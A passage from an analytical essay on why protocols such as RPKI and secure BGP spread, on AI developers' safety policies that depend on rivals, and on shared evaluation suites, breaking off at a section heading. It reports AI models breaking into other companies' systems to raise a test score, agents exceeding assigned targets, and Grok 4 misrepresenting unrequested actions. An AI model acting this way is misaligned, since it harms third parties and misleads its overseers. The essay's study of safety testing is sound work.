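In November 2018 three large providers in Africa announced that they would start rejecting invalid routes on 1 April 2019. Workonline started on that day and SEACOM four days later (Maddison, 2019, *RPKI Route Origin Validation*). Missing this date had much milder consequences than missing the ARPANET's flag day, because a provider that started late could still exchange traffic with the others.

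According to Snijders (2020), Cloudflare, Cogent, KPN, PCCW, Tata and Telia were also using RPKI by February 2020, and the Japanese carrier NTT was about to follow. NTT's announcement, *NTT/AS2914 enabled RPKI OV 'invalid = reject' EBGP policies*, describes a gradual reduction in risk, with a little more protection for each partner network whose routes an operator checks. An operator can therefore get part of the benefit without waiting for its partners to check routes too.

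Signing has since become normal. Madory and Snijders (2024) reported in *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* that more than half of IPv4 routes had valid records by 1 May 2024, and Snijders (2024) estimated in *RPKI ROA deployment now at 50%* that 70% of traffic was going to destinations with valid records. Hermoso gives a figure of 60.3% of IPv4 routes for February 2026. Coverage reached 67.43% of all announced blocks on 29 June 2026, according to Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes, But Four Attack Classes Slip Right Past* (2026). Some of the growth has been sudden. The monitoring company Kentik reports that China signed the vast majority of its routes within weeks, which looks more like the result of a few central decisions than of thousands of separate ones.

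Rejection lags well behind, with support at only 26.6% of APNIC's measurement points in February 2026. The figure was 61.3% in the North American region and 13.2% in the Asia Pacific. Hermoso notes that a country's figure can climb quickly once a few major carriers start, because they handle traffic for many smaller networks.

Origin records do not stop an attacker who names the right origin and invents the rest of the path. Secure versions of BGP, such as S-BGP, were meant to prevent this by having each network along a path sign the announcement. A network can verify the whole path only if every network on it takes part, so the first adopters get little benefit. *Securing BGP Incrementally* (Suchara, Avramopoulos and Rexford, 2007) observed that operators had not widely deployed any of these versions, and concluded that a viable one would have to offer benefits early on. None has come into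 general use since. Some operators have started using a less demanding method, in which a network publishes a list of its providers. APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) counts 556 networks with such a list at the end of 2025, up from 87 a year earlier. By comparison, 52,661 networks appeared in origin records.

### Simulations of secure BGP

*Modeling Adoptability of Secure BGP Protocols* (Chan, Dash and colleagues, 2006) simulated how secure BGP might spread if each network considered only its own interests. The simulation started with a set of networks that had already adopted. In each round, every other network adopted if doing so would immediately improve its security by more than a fixed amount, which represented the cost of switching. A network's security was the chance that a single malicious network elsewhere could not divert a randomly chosen piece of the traffic passing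 through it.

Adoption was nearly all or nothing. When the 25 best-connected networks adopted first, S-BGP spread to essentially the whole Internet if the required improvement was below 2.3 percentage points, and stalled if it was higher. This threshold was hard to see in the first round, because the number of networks adopting in that round changed smoothly with the required improvement. The jump came from later rounds, in which each adoption made the next more worthwhile. Chan and colleagues found such a threshold in every version they tried.

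They then used the threshold to compare protocols, since a protocol with a higher threshold can spread despite higher costs. If attackers could eavesdrop anywhere on the Internet, checking the origin and the first step of the path did almost as well as checking the whole path. The full check gave useful extra protection only after many networks had joined, when adoption would have continued anyway. If attackers could see only the announcements sent to them, the threshold for S-BGP was about ten times higher than for weaker schemes, because a few early adopters could protect each other.

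The choice of first adopters also mattered. The 25 best-connected networks gave a higher threshold than all American government networks or all American universities, even though those groups were about ten times larger. Chan and colleagues suggest releasing a protocol in stages, each worth its own cost, so that no network has to make one large, unprofitable change. They also argue, as Avramopoulos later did, that incremental deployability is neither necessary nor sufficient for adoption.

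These thresholds are hard to apply to real decisions. Chan and colleagues could not convert them into money. They also assumed that costs rise in proportion to traffic and that operators adopt to improve security.

In *Let the Market Drive Deployment*, Gill, Schapira and Goldberg (2011) doubted that security alone would motivate networks to adopt secure BGP, so they looked at revenue instead. They proposed that networks using secure BGP should choose a fully secure path when two paths are otherwise equally good. Internet providers could then attract paying traffic by adopting it. Providers would also install a simple version for their customers, since 85% of networks have no customers of their own and little reason to spend money on secure BGP. Governments or industry groups would persuade a few well-connected networks to adopt it first.

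They simulated this on a map of about 36,000 networks. In the main example, ten networks adopted first: Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Akamai and Limelight, plus five of the largest carriers. A provider then adopted if it expected adoption to increase its customer traffic by more than 5%. In the end, 85% of networks adopted, and 65% of all paths were secure.

Competition drove most of the adoption of secure BGP. In one case, two providers offered the carrier Sprint equally good routes to the same customer. One adopted secure BGP and took the traffic, and by the fourth round the other had lost so much that it adopted too. Its traffic jumped to more than 125% of the starting level, then fell back as more rivals adopted. Providers that never adopted ended up with 13% less traffic on average. So providers lost more by staying out as others joined, which is the reverse of free riding.

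Secure BGP spread less when adoption was expensive. If providers needed a gain of 10% or more to adopt, the choice of first adopters became critical, and starting with 200 random networks led to less adoption than starting with the five best-connected ones. If they needed 50%, starting with the 200 best-connected networks brought in 53% of networks, but nearly all of these were customers running the simple version. About a fifth of providers did not adopt under any conditions, because they had no competition for their customers' traffic. Under a different assumption about how providers earn money, some gained by switching secure BGP off again.

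Randy Bush, a veteran network engineer, argues in *Do Not Complicate Routing Security with Voodoo Economics* (2011) that real business relationships between networks have significant exceptions to the pattern assumed in the study's simulation, and that the results may depend on that pattern. Gill and colleagues themselves say they can't predict how adoption would go.

Nobody has tried their plan for path security. The history of origin validation matches both simulations in that large, well-connected networks were among the first to reject invalid routes. It also shows how much cost matters. In Chan and colleagues' second scenario, checking origins alone would have to be about ten times cheaper than S-BGP to spread as easily. In practice, operators have adopted origin validation but not full path security.

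### Why senders still slow down

TCP congestion control is hard for any theory based on immediate gains to explain, because slowing down became the norm even though a sender gets more capacity by not doing so. Thaler and Aboba put congestion control in the same class as NAT, since one party can change it alone and benefit. But a sender can switch to a greedier method just as easily.

Avramopoulos attributes this restraint to fear of retaliation. In his 2018 paper, he also calls congestion control an institution for sharing a common resource, and he cites Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist who studied how communities manage fisheries and pastures without ruining them. Members of such communities can usually see who is taking too much, but a computer on a crowded link can detect only that some of its data is missing. It can't easily identify who is responsible, and the other senders may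 be gone a second later, so it would be hard to maintain a credible threat of retaliation.

Most people keep their software's default settings, so the companies and volunteers who write operating systems decide how millions of computers share a link. These developers are few, they deal with each other for years, and outsiders can measure how their software behaves, so the repeated game is more plausible with them as the players. They would also suffer if their own users' machines began to crowd each other out.

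The restraint is not complete, however. TCP divides a link's capacity among connections, so a program that opens several at once gets several shares. The norm has survived even though this is fairly common, perhaps because each program takes only somewhat more than its share and doesn't bring the link to a halt.

### Selection and outside help

Engineers tend to write about the protocols they remember, mostly striking successes and famous disappointments. Guérin and colleagues tried to correct for this by drawing a sample of around 251 from about 2,500 Internet standards. They recorded whether each had spread widely among its intended users, then used logistic regression to estimate how various features changed the odds.

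Standards that made other protocols more useful were more likely to succeed. Those that had to displace an existing protocol, or that were incompatible with an earlier version, were more likely to fail. In the group that includes IPv6, standards were also more likely to fail if they needed adoption across the whole Internet or changes to other protocols. Among routing standards, only improvements in security and scalability stood out, and both were associated with success.

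The regression gave IPv6 a 1.5% chance of success, compared with 75% for a similar protocol that was backward compatible, could spread gradually and required no changes to other protocols. About half of Google's users now have IPv6 anyway, largely because IPv4 addresses ran out, which had nothing to do with IPv6's design. The 75% estimate is uncertain, because protocols that are easy to adopt may differ from the rest in other ways, such as attempting less. Guérin also doubts that IPv6 could have avoided changes to other protocols while making addresses four times as long.

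The protocols that spread slowly had outside help. Card companies forced merchants to use HTTPS, browser makers later penalised sites without it, governments required IPv6, and Dutch domain owners had financial incentives to sign their domains. These cases therefore don't show that a protocol with little benefit for its first users would have spread unaided. AT&T's early decision to reject invalid routes is better evidence because it was voluntary, but it put very little traffic at risk.

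The number of potential adopters also matters. With tens of thousands of networks, there was a good chance that a few, like Reliance Jio or AT&T, would find it worthwhile to adopt a protocol early. There are only about a dozen frontier developers, and possibly none of them would find it worthwhile to adopt a safety standard early.

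## Do AI developers make their safety measures depend on what rivals do?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published policies that make some safety measures depend on what their rivals do. These conditions apply mainly to delaying models and keeping strict safeguards on them. Both companies test their models for dangerous abilities whatever their rivals do, and in the second half of 2026 both also held back work without waiting for others to do the same.

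### Clauses about rivals

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. It separates Anthropic's own plans, which the company expects to carry out whatever other companies do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. The plans include filters that stop its models helping people make chemical and biological weapons, and a public report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The industry recommendations are more ambitious, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

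Anthropic says it had previously promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whether or not other developers did the same. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes a commitment to pause. Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect. According to Semafor, one executive explained that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

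In an appendix, Anthropic sets out what it will do in three situations. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same case, it will match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary. In the third situation, if a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay development or release.

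In the appendix, Anthropic makes no promise about the hardest case, in which a careless competitor is close behind. It clarified in April 2026 that it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the appendix does not cover. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company has basically given up hard commitments and now relies on arguments that it finds reasonable.

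Anthropic also allows itself to go ahead with a risky model on the grounds that other companies' models already pose similar risks. If it relies on this reasoning, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve.

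OpenAI has safeguards in place but reserves the right to loosen them in response to a rival. In a clause from April 2025, it writes that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared.

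The main rules in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* do not mention rivals. OpenAI will not release a model with what it calls High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model with Critical capability needs safeguards even during development. These rules may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework after a model called Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

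Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI set conditions for halting a model's release, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies. Google DeepMind and Meta also set conditions for halting development. None of the twelve companies is Chinese.

A policy can also depend on rivals through how it defines danger, even if it doesn't mention them. Meta bases its thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat. Read literally, this means a model can fall below the threshold because a rival has already released one that can do the same thing. Fixed baselines avoid this problem because they don't change when a competitor releases a dangerous model. For its biological weapons threshold, OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. Anthropic's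 threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons gives the best models of 2023 as an example of a baseline.

### How a condition changes a rival's choice

A developer can make a conditional commitment, promising to take a safety measure if its rivals do too, or it can reserve the right to drop the measure if they don't. These two policies give rivals different incentives. Suppose developers A and B are considering a safeguard that costs each adopter 3, and each adoption benefits both developers by 2. A developer that adopts alone loses 1, and if both adopt, each gains 1. But each would gain 2 if only the other adopted, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. B's payoff depends on which policy A announces.

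| A's policy | B gets by adopting | B gets by not adopting |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt whatever B does | 1 | 2 |
| Adopt only if B does | 1 | 0 |
| Adopt, with a 50% chance of stopping if B doesn't | 1 | 1 |

If developer A adopts a safeguard unconditionally, developer B does better by free riding. If A makes its adoption conditional on B's, B can't benefit from A's safeguard without adopting it too. An escape clause, which lets A stop if B doesn't adopt, gives B a reason to adopt only if A is more than 50% likely to use the clause.

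OpenAI says only that it "may" adjust its requirements, and it promises to stay more protective than the rival if it does. These limits make the clause safer for the public but also less of a deterrent. If A could drop only half the safeguard, B would still get a payoff of at least 1 by staying out, so A's threat would never make B strictly better off adopting.

The clauses also have different effects when developers can't tell what their rivals are doing. Anthropic has to match its competitors' precautions only if it has strong evidence that all of them are careful, and it admits it will often lack the information to tell. OpenAI can loosen its safeguards only after confirming that somebody else has been careless. Without that evidence, Anthropic's clause does not oblige it to delay, but OpenAI has to keep its safeguards.

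A promise that depends on every competitor is also unlikely to take effect, just as a suite that works only if all five developers run it is unlikely to get started. Escape clauses can take effect too easily, since one careless company can give all the others permission to loosen their safeguards.

If every developer copied Anthropic's clause about careful competitors, none would have to go first, because each would be waiting for evidence about the others. Anthropic's promise to copy better safeguards avoids this problem because a single competitor can trigger it. A company that cares about overall safety has more reason to adopt a safeguard early if Anthropic will try to follow.

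Conditional commitments also have to be believable. In the example, once B has adopted the safeguard, A gets a payoff of 2 by breaking its promise but only 1 by keeping it. Anthropic's policy is voluntary, and the company's board can change it. The company issued five versions between February and July 2026. Most of the changes after the first were small, but a competitor deciding whether to rely on the policy would still have to allow for another rewrite.

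### What Amodei and Altman asked for and promised

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for rules that would bind all developers of the largest models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed treating these models somewhat like aircraft. Outside experts would have to test them, and the government could block the release of any that posed unacceptable risks. He also offered substantial financial backing for Anthropic's legislative proposals. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse the company of seeking strict rules to protect its dominance.

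A month later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The statement was another request for joint action and did not commit its signatories to slowing down.

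In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked companies to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, democratic governments to work with the industry on the pace of AI, and the United States to pursue coordination with China. Anthropic committed to the first request without waiting for anyone else. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. He added that the company did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before working on safety.

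OpenAI kept that promise two months later. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it announced agreements with four organisations. The assessors publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Altman was less definite about slowing down. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. A few days later he said that putting more emphasis on safety would have a cost but would be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* (Kanchwala) reported that he also said pacing did not mean stopping. OpenAI's policy chief said that month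 that the company had been in talks with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

On 30 November Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman made a more detailed request in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing a series of capability thresholds. At each one, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground, and that common rules would let each company know what its rivals had to do. OpenAI has not yet proposed an exact threshold or a way of passing the first check.

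### Measures taken without waiting

OpenAI had already slowed down on its own by then. In the summer of 2026, its models broke into the systems of two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. However, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, so the pause did not delay that model's release for long.

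OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* points to two developments, the breach and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold. Neither concerned how careful OpenAI's rivals were. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, OpenAI says the pause puts it at a competitive disadvantage.

But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to act. A developer whose models break into other companies' systems could face lawsuits and lose customers. The pause is therefore better evidence that a developer will act alone when a danger threatens its own business than when it mainly threatens other people.

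Anthropic's latest step may be its most expensive. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Amodei wrote on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he described Anthropic's recent measures as "voluntary and unilateral" and proposed legislation that would impose similar rules on everyone. Anthropic can still develop models during the pause, so it gives up less than it would by stopping work altogether.

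### Reasons and excuses

A company can have two honest reasons for waiting for its rivals: it may expect to lose business by acting alone, or it may believe that acting alone would not make the world safer. Anthropic gives the second reason. It argues that if it paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. A report summarised by Fudan University similarly concludes that a pause by one company would accomplish much less than a collective one. But a company that doesn't want to pause could give the same reason and set a condition that it expects rivals never to meet.

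The two honest reasons call for different remedies. A subsidy or a grateful customer can make up for lost business, but neither would persuade a company to pause if it thinks pausing is useless. A quick shared evaluation suite avoids much of that second objection because a company can test its models without falling far behind.

If companies make safety measures conditional on rivals' behavior because of real competitive pressure, they should attach conditions to measures that give competitors an advantage, such as delays, and not to measures that take little effort. Anthropic's policy fits this pattern, since it commits to regular reports unconditionally but attaches conditions to its longest potential delays. However, a company looking for excuses would also try hardest to avoid the most burdensome measures, so the pattern is only weak evidence of a company's motive.

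Whether a company tries to bring about the condition it has named is more informative. Amodei has offered money for legislation that would bind both Anthropic and its rivals. He also says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his own account of his strategy, and campaigning for a law carries little risk if Congress is unlikely to pass it. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic kept supporting a strict bill once it had a real chance of passing.

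A costly safety measure that a developer takes alone is even better evidence, but other motives can be hard to rule out. Siddiqui reported that in September OpenAI was so short of computing capacity that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. The shortage might have given the company a reason besides safety to slow down. To separate the motives, outsiders would need to know what it would have done with the same computing capacity but no safety problem. Internal estimates of lost revenue, written before the decision, would help.

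The most direct test is what a company does once its rivals have met its condition. Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in admitting outside evaluators, and it did, though this measure was fairly easy to adopt. OpenAI has also promised to announce any loosening of its safeguards in response to a rival, so outsiders could check whether the rival had released something dangerous. Anthropic's pause is a harder test for OpenAI, because OpenAI has argued that a company loses ground by holding back alone, and one of its main competitors is now holding back.

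## Which parts of a shared evaluation suite are worth adopting alone?

A full shared evaluation suite has five parts: software for running tests, the tests themselves, rules for reporting results, checking by outsiders, and a duty to act on a bad result. A developer could adopt some of these without the rest. The most expensive step a suite could require is delaying a model's release, as Anthropic is now doing. Other parts cost much less.

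A plausible hypothesis is that a developer benefits from adopting the software and the tests even if no others do, that comparable reporting works only if enough developers take part, and that a duty to hold back a model puts a developer that adopts it alone at a disadvantage. The evidence mostly fits, but reporting is an important exception because outsiders can compare models already on sale whether or not the developers cooperate.

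| Part | Main costs | Benefit to a lone adopter | Further benefit when others join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Moving existing tests to it, retraining staff | Less software to write and maintain | Other users fix faults and add features |
| Tests | Staff time, computing, replacing tests that go stale | Finding faults in its own model | More people write tests |
| Reporting rules | Publishing weaknesses, running tests in a fixed way | A public record, but little to compare it with | Customers can compare models |
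| Outside checking | Fees, access to confidential systems, bad publicity | A second opinion, and results that people are more likely to believe | Checkers can reuse their methods |
| Duty to act | Delayed or lost sales | A more believable promise | Fewer rivals free to sell whatever their results |

### Software for running tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released a free, open-source toolkit called Inspect in May 2024. Researchers use it to build multi-step tests, run them on different models, score the results and keep detailed logs. A companion library, Inspect Evals, has more than 200 ready-made tests.

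Inspect can save a lone user a lot of work. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, the testing organisation Apollo Research abandoned its own software after trying Inspect for three months. Apollo said that Inspect had features that "would take us months to build ourselves", such as secure sandboxes, where a model can run code without damaging anything outside them. METR, a nonprofit that also evaluates AI models, has built its own testing platform on top of Inspect.

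Apollo's decision to switch to Inspect is good evidence because Apollo already had software that worked. Frontier developers do too, but their software is probably larger and more closely tied to their other systems, so switching would take more work. AISI names Apollo, METR and unspecified government institutions as users, but no frontier developer. Some may use Inspect without saying so, since companies rarely announce which internal tools they use.

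Apollo would have saved months of work by using Inspect even if nobody else had adopted it. When Inspect came out, Amanda Brock, the head of the open-technology group OpenUK, argued that its success could only be measured by how many companies had committed to using it (OpenUK, *AI Safety Institute Launches AI Model Safety Testing Tool Platform*, 2024). That would be a fair test if Inspect were useless without other users.

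Other users make Inspect better, and more than 240 people have contributed to the software itself. UK AISI points out that before Inspect Evals, many organisations separately wrote code for the same benchmarks, which duplicated work and meant that nobody else reviewed it. A developer can benefit from these improvements without contributing any, but only by using the software. Free riding may therefore reduce the number of contributors, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to avoid Inspect.

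Serious testing also requires somewhere to run untrusted code, a way to manage calls to models, and a lot of computing power. AISI has now published its methods for all three, and users can adopt one component at a time.

### The tests

Tests take a long time to write and then go stale. Anthropic says this can happen because the tests end up in the training data of new models or because models become so capable that the tests no longer measure anything interesting.

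Anthropic's Petri, released in October 2025, automates much of the work of testing a model's behaviour. A researcher describes a situation, and an AI model called the auditor talks to the model under test, playing the users and software tools in that situation. Another model, the judge, then scores the transcript for behaviour such as deceiving the user or helping with a harmful request. Anthropic says a researcher can test an idea with only minutes of hands-on effort.

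The second version, described in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), had 181 scenarios. Anthropic ran each scenario twice on every model, once with its own Claude as the auditor and once with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI then scored every transcript, for 1,086 scores per model. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both since superseded, did best overall. Grok 4, from xAI, deceived users unusually often. It would take actions nobody had asked for and then misrepresent them when questioned.

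Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, without waiting for rivals to adopt it. That suggests the tests are worth the effort for a single developer, although Anthropic wrote Petri and so did not have to switch to it. Anthropic also reports that AISI made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic does not name a rival developer that runs Petri on its own models. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* mentions a collaboration with OpenAI, but there Anthropic was testing OpenAI's models.

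Anthropic gave xAI a free report on Grok 4's faults when it published Petri's results. A developer could save money by waiting for others to test its models, but the results would arrive only after release, when customers might already have found the same faults. The developer has to run the tests itself to find them earlier. Much of the benefit of testing before release therefore goes to the developer that does it, so a lone adopter has more reason to run the tests than the five-developer example, which treats the benefit as public, would suggest.

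A developer can also share a test without revealing everything it knows. An online summary of *Petri* describes the tool as a smaller, public version of an audit that Anthropic runs internally.

### Results that customers can compare

Almost all frontier developers publish results on the same tests of what their models can do, such as SWE-bench Verified, which measures programming ability, but few do so for safety. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) looked for published results for seven leading models on nine benchmarks for safety and related qualities, and found that most were missing. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had published results on more than two of the benchmarks. The report notes that developers do test safety internally but rarely disclose results on a common set of benchmarks.

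Commercial incentives probably explain much of the difference. A high programming score can attract customers, so a developer gains by publishing one even if its rivals do not. A high safety score may be less useful because so many models have one. On HELM Safety, a standard collection of safety tests, most models released in 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1. A developer that publishes a poor score may also look worse than a rival that publishes nothing.

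AILuminate is an attempt by the nonprofit MLCommons to make safety results comparable. MLCommons grew out of a project for comparing the speed of machine-learning systems. AILuminate tests chatbots with prompts in 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and weapons of mass destruction. For each language, MLCommons has 12,000 public practice prompts and another 12,000 that it keeps private for the official test. A group of specialised AI models identifies the answers that break the rules.

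The grades depend on how a chatbot compares with a reference system. Suppose the reference system gives 1,000 bad answers to the 12,000 private prompts. A chatbot with fewer than 500 bad answers would be "Very Good", one with 500 to 1,500 "Good", one with up to 3,000 "Fair", and anything worse "Poor". To be "Excellent", it would need bad answers to fewer than 12 prompts, or 0.1% of them.

A difference of one grade may not mean much. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) reports that the range of likely error can cover more than one grade. Its automatic judges are designed to let few bad answers through, so they wrongly reject many safe ones. They make the same kind of mistake on the reference system, which removes much, but not all, of the effect on grades.

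The test also covers only part of what worries frontier developers. Each conversation consists of one prompt and one answer, so AILuminate can't test whether an AI agent would break into another company's computers. It doesn't include expert attackers who adapt their prompts to a particular model, either. In a related study by the company PRISM Eval, automated rewriting raised the success rate of such prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

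AILuminate's published grades are poor evidence of adoption. MLCommons included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its first results because it considered them the companies of greatest public interest, and it let sponsors choose to be included too. Google and Meta employees helped write the benchmark, and Ghosh and colleagues thank an OpenAI employee for help. Their help shows that these companies were interested, but not that any of them uses the grades to decide what to release. The grades Stanford HAI reported in 2026 were for old models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

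However, MLCommons could grade these companies without first persuading them to adopt anything, and Anthropic did the same with Petri. One competent tester can therefore compare models on sale, which would otherwise require several developers to agree. A developer with safe models gains from this even if its rivals would rather not disclose how safe theirs are. Developers must still agree to comparisons of unreleased models and to tests that require them to switch off some of their safeguards.

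### Checking by outsiders

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried a limited form of outside checking. Each ran its internal safety tests on the other's models and published the results. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of their models' safeguards so that the tests could run.

OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models followed the developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but were generally easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. They also refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in tests of factual accuracy. Anthropic found that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped with misuse more readily than o3, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). Neither company found a model that seemed seriously misaligned.

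These results don't give a reliable ranking. OpenAI warned that each company knew its own models better and had different access to the other's. Claude had an advantage on some of OpenAI's test conversations because they came from people who had been trying to break OpenAI's models specifically. In another test, Claude appeared weaker than o3 until OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader.

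The benefit to OpenAI seems to have been modest. Anthropic's findings mostly matched problems OpenAI was already working on, though some tests covered behaviour OpenAI had not made a priority. All the models were already on sale, so the exercise could not catch faults before release. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* later reported that the companies had nearly agreed to test each other's systems.

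OpenAI said that the tests were fairly easy to run but that more standardisation would make them easier to repeat. Standardisation would matter more in a larger group. If every developer tests every other, two developers need two sets of tests, five need 20, and twelve need 132. With a shared suite and one trusted tester, twelve developers would need only twelve. Two developers can start without the rest, but checking takes less work for each developer as others adopt the same methods.

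Outside checking can also begin with a single company. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own. Anthropic published an independent review by METR with the report. An outside review gives readers more reason to believe a conclusion like this, whether or not other developers have their own reports reviewed. Some companies have since gone further and given outside evaluators access like that of their own staff.

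Testing by outsiders carries risks. In July 2026 AISI began a routine test in which AI agents had to break into simulated networks. It later told OpenAI that some of the agents had gone beyond their assigned targets. OpenAI reports that two of the 19 incidents involved its model GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another developer's models. OpenAI learned something about its model, but when agents go beyond their targets, they could also harm other people and leave the developer with the blame.

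### A duty to act on the results

None of these tools requires developers to hold back a model that does badly. Ghosh and colleagues advise organisations that use AILuminate to consider a process for acting on the results, but leave the decision to them.

A developer that runs the tests can already delay a model if it dislikes the results. A binding duty to delay adds no information and removes the option of going ahead, so it can benefit a lone adopter financially only by changing what other people do, for instance if a cautious customer trusts the developer more. A long delay could cost the developer a great deal in lost sales.

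Adoption by other developers would help less than it might seem. If five developers accept the duty to hold back a model that fails the test, and one model fails, its developer has to wait while the other four keep selling. All five might therefore want an easier test, since none can be sure that its next model will pass.

A duty also requires more accurate tests than the other parts of a suite do. If a delay costs a developer $100 million and the suite wrongly fails one safe model in 20, even a developer whose models are all safe would lose an average of $5 million per release. Petri's scores would be hard to use for a pass mark because, as Anthropic explains, they depend on how many scenarios offer a chance to misbehave. They are mainly useful for comparing models.

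Developers accept some duties on their own, such as OpenAI's rule about models with High capability. But OpenAI chooses the tests and can rewrite the rule. It would lose some of that control if an outside body set the pass mark, so its present policy is weak evidence that it would accept a shared duty.

### Evidence that testing pays

The tests clearly find faults, but how much a developer gains from finding them is much less certain. Anthropic regularly uses Petri, which suggests that it considers the tool worth the effort. There seems to be no published estimate of how much money a developer saves by finding a fault before release, or of how many such faults it would have missed without a shared test.

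The evidence for saved engineering work is better, because Apollo gave up its own software and could report what it gained. METR's use of Inspect also supports this. But both organisations specialise in testing models, and a frontier developer with hundreds of engineers may find it easier to spare months of work.

There is little evidence that customers reward testing. MLCommons says its benchmarks help inform purchasers, and VentureBeat reports that OpenAI and Anthropic thought their joint exercise would help businesses choose models. Neither claim includes an example of a customer who chose a model because of its results. In a survey of business leaders reported by Stanford HAI, 36% said ISO/IEC 42001, an AI management standard, influenced how they used AI responsibly. So some customers do pay attention to standards, but this one covers how an organisation manages AI, not how a particular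 model scores. Developers could learn more by recording how often large customers ask for safety results and whether they buy less when there are none.

Testing early might also make it easier to comply with later laws. Anthropic published its sabotage report partly to practise for obligations it might one day have under its own policy, which suggests it expected to learn from doing the work early. MLCommons may later ask for disclosures consistent with the risk framework of NIST, the American standards agency, and a developer could then reuse the same documents for other purposes. But there seems to be no evidence that using Inspect, Petri or AILuminate has made it easier for anyone to comply with a law.

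There seems to be no public example of an insurer offering a developer better terms for running a shared suite. An insurer would first need to know whether models with good results lead to fewer claims. That would be hard to establish with only about a dozen frontier developers and models that change every few months.

The case for adopting a suite alone therefore rests mainly on saved work and on finding faults. Sales, legal savings and cheaper insurance are possible, but a developer should not count on them to cover the cost.

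### Releasing the parts in order

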